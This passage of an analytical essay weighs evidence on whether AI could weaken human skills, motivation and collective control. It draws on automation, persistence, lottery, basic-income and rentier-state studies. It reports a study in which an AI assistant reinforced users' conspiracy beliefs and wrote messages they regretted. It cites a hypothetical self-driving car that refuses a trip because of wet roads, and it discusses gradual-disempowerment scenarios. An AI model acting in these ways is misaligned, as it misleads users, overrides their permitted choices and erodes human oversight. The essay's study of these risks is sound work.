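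If machines do more of the routine work, output rises at once. But each expert needs fewer novices, so some novices who would have learned from the best experts learn from less skilled ones and later teach less well themselves, even though every novice may still have a job. In one of Ide's numerical illustrations, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by about 68 per cent, while growth drops from about 30 to 10 per cent per period. After three periods, each roughly a decade judging by his discount rate, the gain has gone, and from then on output is lower than it would have been without the machines.

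Experts have too little reason to prevent this. A novice might want to pay to train beside the best surgeon in the country, but she has no money, and no bank will lend against know-how it can't inspect or repossess. Instead, she works long hours for low pay in exchange for training. When a machine does that work better, she has nothing left to offer. Ide shows that the resulting loss to later generations can outweigh the immediate gain.

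The size of the loss is uncertain. AEI's *Learning by Doing* cites Ide's estimate that automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks would reduce long-run growth in American output by 0.05 percentage points a year. After a century, output would be about 5 per cent lower, a real loss but far from the collapse of civilisation. Automating more tasks would increase the loss.

Automation could also help novices learn. If it saves the best experts enough time, they can run more projects and take on more juniors in total. Some routine tasks teach juniors nothing, so automating them doesn't hurt their training. New technology also creates tasks. Ide observes that spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to tidy and complicated formulas to check.

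He thinks the early evidence points more towards displacement. He cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, with no effect on senior staff. But he notes that researchers in Denmark found little effect of chatbots on earnings. None of these studies tracks whom the displaced juniors later learn from, which matters most in his model. The evidence that mentors matter is better. At one large company, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

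### Tasmania and the number of practitioners

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago, leaving perhaps a few thousand people on the island. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the islanders then lost some of their more complex tools because their population was too small to keep up the skills. If he is right, a society can lose knowledge over many generations without anyone becoming lazy.

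In Henrich's model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or talent. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one will surpass the master and become the next model to copy. If nobody does, skill declines. If a typical copy falls short by a, and copies vary with a spread of b, average skill changes in each generation by −a + b(0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of learners. Maintaining a skill takes about 600 learners when a is seven times b, and about 4,500 when the skill is harder and a is nine times b.

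Critics dispute both the history and the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology, according to which Tasmanians lost only simple bone tools and kept making more complex things such as stone tools, clothes and canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes work by the anthropologist Dwight Read, who argues that other small populations have kept very complex technologies, though Henrich has replied to it.

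The mathematical result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Bentley and O'Brien object, as reported in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, that the result depends on learners strongly preferring the best masters and on a distribution of skill in which outstanding learners are fairly common. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity. In an experiment on making paper planes, people who could copy from only one other person improved over successive rounds, while those who could copy from two or four did not, perhaps because seeing several designs at once overloaded their memory.

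Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolated societies forget what they know, but the point about numbers could still apply to AI. A country of sixty million people might have only fifty who can still do a particular operation by hand, so for that skill it would resemble a very small island. Unlike the Tasmanians, it would have books, films and machines to teach from, which would preserve a great deal. But a film of a surgeon at work shows what she does and not always what she notices, and nobody knows how many practising surgeons it takes to pass that on.

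## Comfort and the will to act

People who have lost a skill can often relearn it if they want to, so the long-run risk depends heavily on whether people who get what they want without effort stop wanting to act. In his TEDx talk *AI and the Hidden Price of Comfort*, Popgeorgiev (2025) imagines a morning in 2050 when the bed lifts its owner upright, a robot brings breakfast, and nobody knows what day it is because it no longer matters. He thinks that without effort people will neither act nor grow. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that AI had the opposite effect, because handing over as much as possible left time for bigger, more ambitious projects.

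Both could be right, but about different people. The evidence comes from several fields and is easy to misread because four conditions can look alike to an observer.

### Four ways of not working

Leisure is time that people spend as they like. An accountant who takes Fridays off to sail may exert herself more in the boat than at her desk. Idleness is doing very little, whether or not by choice. A man who has lost his job may be idle all afternoon although he badly wants to work. Giving up on a hard task concerns only that task, since someone can abandon a crossword and then go to band practice. Psychologists study giving up by measuring persistence, or how long people keep trying.

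A person with no aims has nothing she wants to bring about. Hedonistic complacency is a lack of aims that comes from comfort and pleasure. A person in this state can still be busy all day doing whatever her phone suggests.

The argument is about people who lose their aims, but researchers mostly measure hours of work, hours of leisure or skipped questions, which are easier to count.

### Giving up when the help stops

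Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiments on AI and persistence, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In each, they randomly assigned people to work either with a GPT-5 chatbot or without AI. Then they took the chatbot away and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone, with a button to skip any problem.

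In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems before the test. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The two later experiments had a similar design, one with 11 fraction problems and the other with five reading questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved in the test (AI / control) | Skipped in the test (AI / control) |
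|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The large gaps in the first row partly result from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They wanted to leave out people who could not do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users. The AI group therefore kept most of its weakest members, unlike the control group.

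This could greatly affect the result. Suppose the AI group should have lost the same share of people, about 44 more, and that those 44 solved a tenth of the test problems. Without them, the AI group's score would rise from 57 to about 72 per cent, almost level with the controls. This is only an illustration, but it shows why the first experiment is weak evidence on its own.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in their second experiment. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed similar shares of the two groups. The controls also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so both groups lost a form of help. The AI group still solved fewer problems, but the measured difference in skipping, one extra skipped problem for every 11 people, was not statistically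 significant.

The AI group's worse results came mainly from people who had asked for answers. About 61 per cent of the group said they mostly did this, and they solved 65 per cent of the test problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the controls. The few who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89 per cent.

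The researchers did not assign people to ask for hints or answers, so the study does not establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Someone in a hurry might ask for answers and also skip questions later. The groups did equally well on the easy problems beforehand, which is some reassurance, but people skipped only about 1 or 2 per cent of those problems, so they were a poor guide to who would give up on harder ones.

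The third experiment is better evidence about persistence. It used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test, and the researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The AI group skipped more questions than the controls. The difference was significant, and remained so when the researchers removed the AI group's two lowest scorers, which lowered its skip rate from 8 to 6 per cent. The absolute numbers are small, at roughly 20 skips out of 255 questions for the AI group and two or three out of 249 for the controls.

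Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who can't see how to begin has less reason to try. In the fraction experiments, the controls had practised more, and one of the three test problems was identical to one they had already worked through, so the AI group's skipping may partly reflect missed practice. The third experiment probably comes closer to measuring motivation, because five reading questions can hardly have taught adults much about reading, though the controls had also seen a panel of test-taking tips.

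Participants received a fixed payment of a few dollars for a session of about 15 minutes, regardless of how many questions they got right. Skipping the last questions was a sensible way to finish early. Both groups had this incentive, so it cannot explain why the AI group skipped more. It does mean that the experiments measured effort on a task that hardly mattered to participants. People who skip fraction problems in a study may still work hard at something they care about, such as rebuilding a motorcycle.

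Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. Either effect could build up with daily use or wear off within an hour. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they cannot tell which happens.

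### Money without work

Lotteries provide a different test because they make people richer at random. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players, comparing those who had won large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5 per cent of the average. Winners worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 2 in 100 stopped working altogether.

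The timing of the fall in earnings is more informative than its size. Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' earnings fell almost at once and then stayed roughly level for ten years. If comfort gradually wore away the wish to work, the effect should have grown each year. It looks as if the winners took some extra free time and otherwise carried on as before. There are signs of a larger effect after ten years, but the sample by then is small and the researchers did not rely on those results.

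When their wealth rises, Americans cut their earnings roughly twice as much as Swedes do. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) found that households earned about $2.30 less a year for every extra $100 of wealth. The reduction was $1.30 in the bottom quarter of the income distribution and $3.10 in the top quarter, even though well-paid jobs are often assumed to be the ones people would do without pay.

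Even a large prize usually left winners needing some income. At the Swedish rate, a prize of about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million, would reduce average earnings to zero, and very few prizes came near that. The lottery studies therefore show what happens when people need their jobs somewhat less. They also contain no data on how winners spent their free time. But Cesarini and colleagues found that income from self-employment fell too, so there is no sign that the winners used their freedom to build businesses.

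A trial of cash payments collected more information about participants' daily lives. Two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, and that the project grew out of Sam Altman's belief that people may need a basic income as AI takes their jobs. The payments raised the average participant's household income by about 40 per cent.

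Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the payments reduced the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. (These figures come from a 2025 revision; an earlier abstract put the fall in employment at 2 points.) In time diaries kept on a phone app, leisure increased more than any other use of participants' time. They spent no more time on exercise, self-improvement or childcare, though many were parents. They expressed more interest in starting a business, but were no more likely to start one.

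This is mildly discouraging for anyone who expects free money to get many people started on projects they had put off, but it is far from a collapse of the will to act. People whose income rose by 40% worked about 5% less, and many people on low incomes would choose an extra hour of leisure a week if they were tired. The effect on earnings grew during the trial, unlike the effect of a Swedish lottery prize, so a longer trial would be useful. Participants also knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

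### Retirement and Marienthal

Retirement removes the need to work from millions of people, usually for good. Most research on retirement concerns memory and reasoning, and the findings conflict. *Effect of retirement on cognitive function*, which followed 3,433 British civil servants, found that verbal memory declined faster in the 14 years after retirement than in the 14 years before, while reasoning and verbal fluency declined steadily throughout. Andel, Finkel and Pedersen (2019), in *The Role of Retirement in Cognitive Aging*, found a similar change in memory among 393 Swedes.

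People often retire because they are already unwell, which makes it hard to isolate retirement's effect on memory. Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, addressed this by using state pension ages in 19 countries. Reaching pension age makes people more likely to retire but presumably doesn't directly affect their memory. Using this comparison, they estimated that retirement helped people remember about 1.3 more words in a test with a maximum score of 20. The estimate is imprecise, with a range from 0.3 to 2.4, and simpler comparisons of the same people found no difference.

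The disagreement may arise partly because jobs differ so much. *The effects of work on cognitive functions* describes how shift work, stress and long hours of sitting can all harm the mind, so leaving a bad job could be good for a person. In a smaller study of 146 people, *Concurrent Changes in 24-Hour Movement Behaviors and Cognitive Function during Retirement Transition*, most test scores improved after retirement, perhaps because people were taking the tests again. The share with depression fell from 18 to 10 per cent, whereas one would expect it to rise if retirement generally destroyed the wish to do things.

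The classic study of people without work suggests the opposite. In 1930 a textile factory closed in Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly every family depended on it. *Marienthal* (1933), by the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, found that the villagers had more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books, although the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly down the main street, stopping often, and struggled to say how they had spent the day. The women walked faster because they still had households to run.

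Marienthal is good evidence that free time does not automatically produce activity. But its people were also poor, living on benefits far below their old wages or on nothing. Hunger, worry and the shame of being out of work when others were not could explain much of their apathy. They had also lost jobs they wanted, which is very different from having everything one wants. In later work Jahoda argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, company, status and shared goals. If she was right, people in a comfortable society without jobs might still share some of Marienthal's apathy.

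Their apathy may not have been permanent, either. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to long-term unemployed people in the same municipality. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more structured days and more social contact.

### Calhoun's mice

Popgeorgiev's main example of death by comfort is an experiment that the American researcher John Calhoun began in 1968. He put four pairs of mice into an enclosure he called Universe 25, with plentiful food and nesting material and no predators. The population grew to about 2,200, and then the mice stopped raising young. Some males withdrew and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. The colony eventually died out.

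Calhoun attributed the collapse mainly to crowding. He thought there were too many adults for the available social roles, and young mice who found no place could not leave the walled enclosure as they would in the wild. Testing whether comfort was the cause would require a second enclosure with plenty of food but few mice. Laboratories around the world come close to this, with mice that have plenty of food, shelter and no predators, and have bred for hundreds of generations.

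The colony also descended from only eight mice, so inbreeding may have contributed to its collapse. Mice don't form life plans, so a mouse that stops courting has not lost one. Universe 25 therefore provides very little evidence about people whose needs are met but who are not confined in crowded conditions.

### Getting used to ease

Research on humans supports the premise better. People adapt to good fortune, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In the cash trial, for example, participants reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second they were back at the level of the control group. If people also get used to ease, tasks that once seemed normal will start to feel like an imposition, much as Liu and colleagues suggest.

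But adaptation could equally prevent complacency. People who no longer enjoy a comfort may want something new, and whether they then act depends on whether the next pleasure requires any effort. A machine that supplies endless novelty could keep people passive even though they never become content.

Many companies already have a reason to build products that do this. A video service funded by advertising earns more when viewers stay for another episode, so its designers test which recommendations and notifications hold people longest. In a 2020 paper, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day. The users spent part of it watching television by themselves, but they also spent more time with friends and family. They became slightly happier, and many used Facebook less after the experiment. So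 people can spend an hour a day on something they would not choose on reflection.

People may also need a reason before they will exert themselves. In a 2010 study, Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang let students either hand in a form nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant place to hand it in. Most students waited when both places offered the same sweet as a reward, but most walked when the sweets were different, even though neither was better. Those who walked were happier afterwards.

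This result seems especially relevant to capable AI. The students were better off when they did something, and a trivial excuse was enough to get them moving, but without one they sat still. People now have many such excuses, because they must go to the shop, fetch a parcel or ask a colleague a question. AI could remove many of these without anyone feeling less free, and people might then become less active and less happy while still getting everything they ask for.

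### Effort that nobody needs

Experiments give some support to Hume's view that rest soon becomes tedious. In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or give themselves an electric shock. All had said earlier that they would pay to avoid the shock, but 12 of the 18 men and six of the 24 women gave themselves at least one. Boredom can therefore push people to act, though not necessarily to do anything worthwhile. A phone would have relieved their boredom more pleasantly.

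Psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory gives a more positive reason to expect people to stay active. It holds that people need autonomy (a sense of acting by their own choice), competence, and close relationships with others. When an activity meets these needs, people do it for its own sake. In an early experiment, Deci paid some students to solve puzzles and left others unpaid. Once the payments stopped, the students who had been paid tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles than the others did. On this theory, people could put in more effort willingly in a society where nobody has to work for money, since wages may have been reducing their interest in the work itself.

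The theory also predicts that an AI system that makes all the decisions would reduce its user's autonomy, and that one that outdoes its user at everything could reduce their sense of competence. Evidence from workplaces is broadly consistent with this. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people who play only a passive part in the early stages of creative work can become less satisfied and do worse work, and that better writers may suffer most. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, employees find work with AI more meaningful when they help make the decisions and remain accountable for the results.

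*Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews which find that generative AI tends to increase students' motivation. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings, because students can enjoy a subject more while they have the tool and still give up sooner when they lose it.

Chess is the best-known example of people continuing an activity after a machine became better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet Chess.com had more than 100 million registered accounts by the end of 2022. People also still race on foot, although vehicles offered a faster and more comfortable way to travel long before computers beat chess champions. More than a million people applied to run the 2026 London Marathon.

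These examples show that people don't always lose interest in doing what machines do better, but some do. The Korean Go master Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be beaten. Go players as a whole did not give up, though, and researchers who examined decades of professional games found that the players' moves improved after AlphaGo appeared.

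Chess tournaments forbid players from consulting a computer, and races forbid runners from using a vehicle. These rules protect the effort and make winning mean something. No such rule covers writing a letter to a friend or planning a holiday, and it would be odd to impose one. People who want to keep doing these things themselves will have to set their own rules and follow them without anyone to enforce them.

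The number of people who take part also matters, because chess could thrive with a few million serious players even if most people had no comparable interest. Nearly all of today's players and runners went to school and expect to earn a living, which presumably taught them to persist at boring or difficult things. It is hard to say whether they would have taken up chess or marathons without that training.

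### Growing up without being needed

All these studies involve people who grew up in a society that needed workers. The lottery winners had usually worked for decades, and the average Swedish player was about 49. Retirees have a lifetime of habits and know they have done their share. Even a 25-year-old in the cash trial had grown up with adults asking what job she wanted to do.

Expectations alone could change how hard people try. *Retirement and Cognition* (Veal, Meng and Andel, 2023) examines "mental retirement", the idea that people have less reason to engage with their work as retirement approaches, so their minds may decline before they leave. The evidence is unsettled, but if the idea is right, a child who expects that nobody will ever need her to do anything would face the same risk from the start.

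Heirs are perhaps the nearest thing to such children. In 1993 the economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found that a single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. That is a much stronger response than the lottery studies suggest, but heirs differ from other people in many ways, and some had probably planned around the money for years. In a separate study, however, Cesarini and colleagues found that parents' lottery wins hardly affected their children's school performance or skills, though most of the prizes were too small to let the children expect a life without work.

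A decisive study would compare people raised in lifelong comfort, among others living the same way, with people raised much as we are now. Nobody could assign families to these groups at random, and the results would take at least thirty years. Comparing one rich heir with his working neighbours isn't a substitute, because he can still see that other people's efforts matter and may want to impress them.

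As a more modest start, researchers could ask children in several countries each year what they are trying to do that no parent or teacher has asked of them, and check later how much of it they did. If children named fewer such aims as AI took over more of ordinary life, that would be the first direct evidence that people were losing their aims, although it would not show whether comfort was the reason.

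## From passive individuals to a society that cannot steer itself

A country where most people had lost their aims could still be well governed by the few who kept theirs. So the enfeeblement argument needs an account of how individual passivity would take away a society's collective agency.

By one account, a society loses the ability to steer itself in three steps. Suppose a city lets an AI system set water prices, choose which pipes to replace and answer complaints. At first, the water department's engineers can tell when the system makes a bad decision. Then they retire, and their successors, who have only watched the system work, lack the skill to check it. Soon nobody at city hall can explain why the east side's pipes are always replaced last, or judge whether the reason is good.

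Next, the residents stop asking for a say, because the water is clean and cheap and meetings about it are dull. Tocqueville expected people in this position to lose the habit of deciding things together, and AI could also start forming their opinions for them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let a language model do this may end up with less coherent preferences and reason less well on their own. But the same technology also makes it easier to take part, since a resident who would never read a 300-page budget might ask a chatbot what it means for her street.

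Finally, the city stops needing the residents' consent. Until now it has needed them to pay their bills, staff the department and stay reasonably calm. If machines do the work and the money comes from elsewhere, residents who later want a change have little to bargain with.

The first two steps are fairly easy to reverse, since the city can train engineers and the residents can start coming to meetings again. Losing bargaining power is more serious because without it, no one has to listen to the residents when they do come. People who never became passive could lose it too.

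### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this loss of bargaining power. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems have needed human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

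In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them earn it by working. If AI does the work, the money that paid for it goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and what workers buy. If a quarter of the workforce goes on strike, the government loses about a fifth of its revenue while the strike lasts. If it gets only 5 per cent from those taxes, it loses little more than 1 per cent. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might never do.

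Ideas and customs have always depended on people to spread them, so any that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and summarise most of what people read, a harmful ideology could keep spreading long after it had ruined the people who believed it.

When people lose influence in one of these areas, it becomes harder for them to keep it in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying. Taxing AI is the obvious remedy, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to do so before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government funded by such a tax would no longer depend on its citizens' earnings, while its citizens would depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would then have to rely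 on the state to stay benevolent.

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's account, competition is enough to displace people, even if nobody is lazy. It puts pressure on governments as well as companies. Machines replace people because the machines have improved, even if people are no less capable than before.

The weak point in this argument is the link between being needed and having influence. Sparta depended on its helots for food, yet they had no say in how it was run. Being needed gives workers influence only if they can withhold their labour, which usually takes some legal protection, a union or the chance to leave. So some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to the need for labour may come from rights that people won by using that need as leverage. Some of those rights might survive for a while after the need had gone.

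Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with all the feedback making matters worse. He argues that people interpret events and react to them, often in advance. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to push them aside might organise, strike or elect a government that restricts it.

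This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a smooth decline into helplessness. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that those who hold out against the pressure will lose to those who don't, and that a state with advanced AI could stop protests before they had any effect. If they are right about the second point, people have to resist while they still have something to withhold. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but it might come too late.

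### An alert country and an idle country

Two imaginary countries help to separate the loss of bargaining power from the loss of will.

The people of the alert country are healthy, well educated and angry. They read the budget, hold evening classes on the AI systems that run the ports, and can explain what is wrong with the housing policy. But their marches every Saturday change nothing, because no company needs to hire them, the government gets its money from AI firms, and machines do the policing.

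In the idle country, hardly anyone works or follows the news, but all the formal powers still function. If parliament votes to change an AI system's goals, they change, and a judge can have the system switched off. The country holds an election every four years, and about one adult in ten votes.

The alert country has more clearly lost control than the idle one. Its people notice mistakes and are already trying as hard as they can to correct them, but they cannot. People in the idle country seldom notice mistakes, but a single scandal might be enough to get their attention, and they could then still correct mistakes by voting.

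The idle country is in more danger than this suggests, though. When only a tenth of adults vote, just over 5 per cent of adults can elect a government that abolishes elections. People who wanted power could easily take it, and most of the others might not hear about it for weeks. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another way for the idle country to lose its powers. Each time a decision bypasses people, their institutions get worse at judging such decisions, until citizens still have the vote but lack the expertise and standing to contest anything. The paper treats this outcome as irreversible, but if a vote could still change what the machines did, people could at least use it to start regaining their expertise.

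Comfort causes the trouble in the idle country but not in the alert country, where people might not be comfortable at all. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which entertainment and pleasant drugs are abundant while land, energy and other basics become too expensive for most people. Any comfort in that future would be a symptom of an economy in which machine thinking is cheap.

Comfort could also keep people from resisting. While they still had plenty of bargaining power, they might not use it because life was getting better every year, and by the time they had a complaint, the power would be gone. This seems the most plausible role for comfort because it requires only two or three decades of ordinary contentment, with no permanent change in people.

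### Does oil money buy political passivity?

Oil-rich states provide a partial test. A government funded by oil can pay its citizens instead of taxing them, so many of them have an income that does not depend on hard work. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and both Kulveit and colleagues and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* compare it with a state funded by AI.

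Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, analysed data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule. The association also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were similarly associated with authoritarian rule, but exports of crops and other commodities were not.

Ross tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which weakens the demand for democracy. They can also afford stronger security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that tend to produce democracy elsewhere. Only the first explanation involves buying people's acquiescence. If stronger security forces explain most of the association, people in oil states may be unhappy with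 their rulers but too frightened to say so.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding itself in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and it was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing the two shows little about oil's effect. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, with data from as far back as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. On the whole they did not, and in many tests they became more democratic. Latin America also goes against the theory. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

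Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that had mostly gone to foreign companies. This is plausible and fits the theory, which is about governments that no longer need their citizens' money. But an effect that appears only in some decades and regions is weak support for a general law about AI.

These studies also measure how countries are governed, and a dictatorship can have restless citizens. Kuwait looks more like the alert country than the idle one. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most who work have government jobs, yet for decades they elected a parliament that interrogated ministers and blocked laws. In 2011 protesters stormed the parliament building to demand that the prime minister resign, and within weeks he did. In 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

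Money does seem to have helped limit unrest in Saudi Arabia. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and higher pay, and the kingdom had few large protests. But he presumably offered the money because he feared what people might do without it, so a ruler with an automated police force might not make such an offer.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* draws the harsher lesson that rentier states have no incentive to look after their people. As evidence, it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil revenue has paid for free schools and hospitals. A government may look after its people even if it does not need their taxes, but it can also stop whenever it likes.

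Pensioners may be a better test than oil states of how income without work affects people's politics. In the American presidential election of 2020, about 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Governments also take good care of pensioners. Since 2011 Britain's policy has been to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. So people who have stopped working can stay politically active, and a government can serve people whose labour it doesn't need.

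Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in a society that still runs on other people's work. Pensioners' votes count partly because officials, police and soldiers would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election. Pensioners also got into the habit of voting when they were younger. A population that had never worked would, like pensioners, have payments to defend, but it would not necessarily have that habit.

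### What people hand over to a chatbot

Conversations with AI provide more direct evidence of what people give up and whether they mind. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the other two authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

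The researchers looked for three kinds of risk. The assistant might leave someone with false beliefs about the world, make her moral judgements for her, or take over actions that ought to express her own values, such as writing to a partner. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values or does next. Losing a skill does not count in itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered by this measure.

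Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant told people that they really were the target of a conspiracy. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

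In a few conversations, the harm had apparently already happened. About 0.048 per cent (roughly 720 conversations) contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief and often acted on it. Another 0.018 per cent (about 270) contained signs that people had done something against their own values. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot. Even a small rate can affect many people, since 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000.

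The classifier may not be very precise. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That is a lenient standard, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers say their method gives a broad picture and should not be treated as a precise measurement.

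They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk, and so did conversations in which people had apparently come to believe something false. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own.

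The difference probably arises because the signs of those last two harms often included regret, while most people who had adopted a false belief still held it. People seem to object when they notice something has gone wrong, so they may fail to resist because they don't notice, not because they have stopped caring. However, the ratings are weak evidence for this, because they come only from people who chose to give them and each covers a whole conversation. Someone might rate a conversation highly for its warm tone and hardly think about the advice.

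The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, though different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study offers less evidence about whole societies, because few of these conversations were about public decisions. But Sharma and colleagues give an example of how individuals' use of AI could affect a society. A woman cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear, but she is busy, so she asks an AI to write her comment to the planning office. The comment does not quite reflect what she thinks. If thousands of people did the same, the officials could read every comment and still not know what the town wanted. The study does not measure how often this happens.

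### Conservatorship and the power to revise

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people would lose their autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their interest. He expects that as machines come to make better decisions, insisting on making one's own will seem foolish, and institutions will start to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones. He imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. Eventually, he argues, AI would place humanity under something like a conservatorship, in which a court transfers a person's right to run her own affairs to a guardian.

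His main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021. During those years she toured and performed difficult routines, so she was evidently very capable. Like the people of the alert country, she had the ability and the will to run her own life but not the power.

Krook says people would have to either assert their agency and get worse results or submit to the AI. But they could also follow its advice while keeping the power to stop. A patient who does whatever her doctor recommends is not under guardianship, because she can change doctors. Spears could not dismiss her father, because a court had given him his authority and it took a court to end the arrangement. So Krook's conclusion depends on his claim that institutions will come to resist human decisions, and he supports that claim mostly with the analogy itself.

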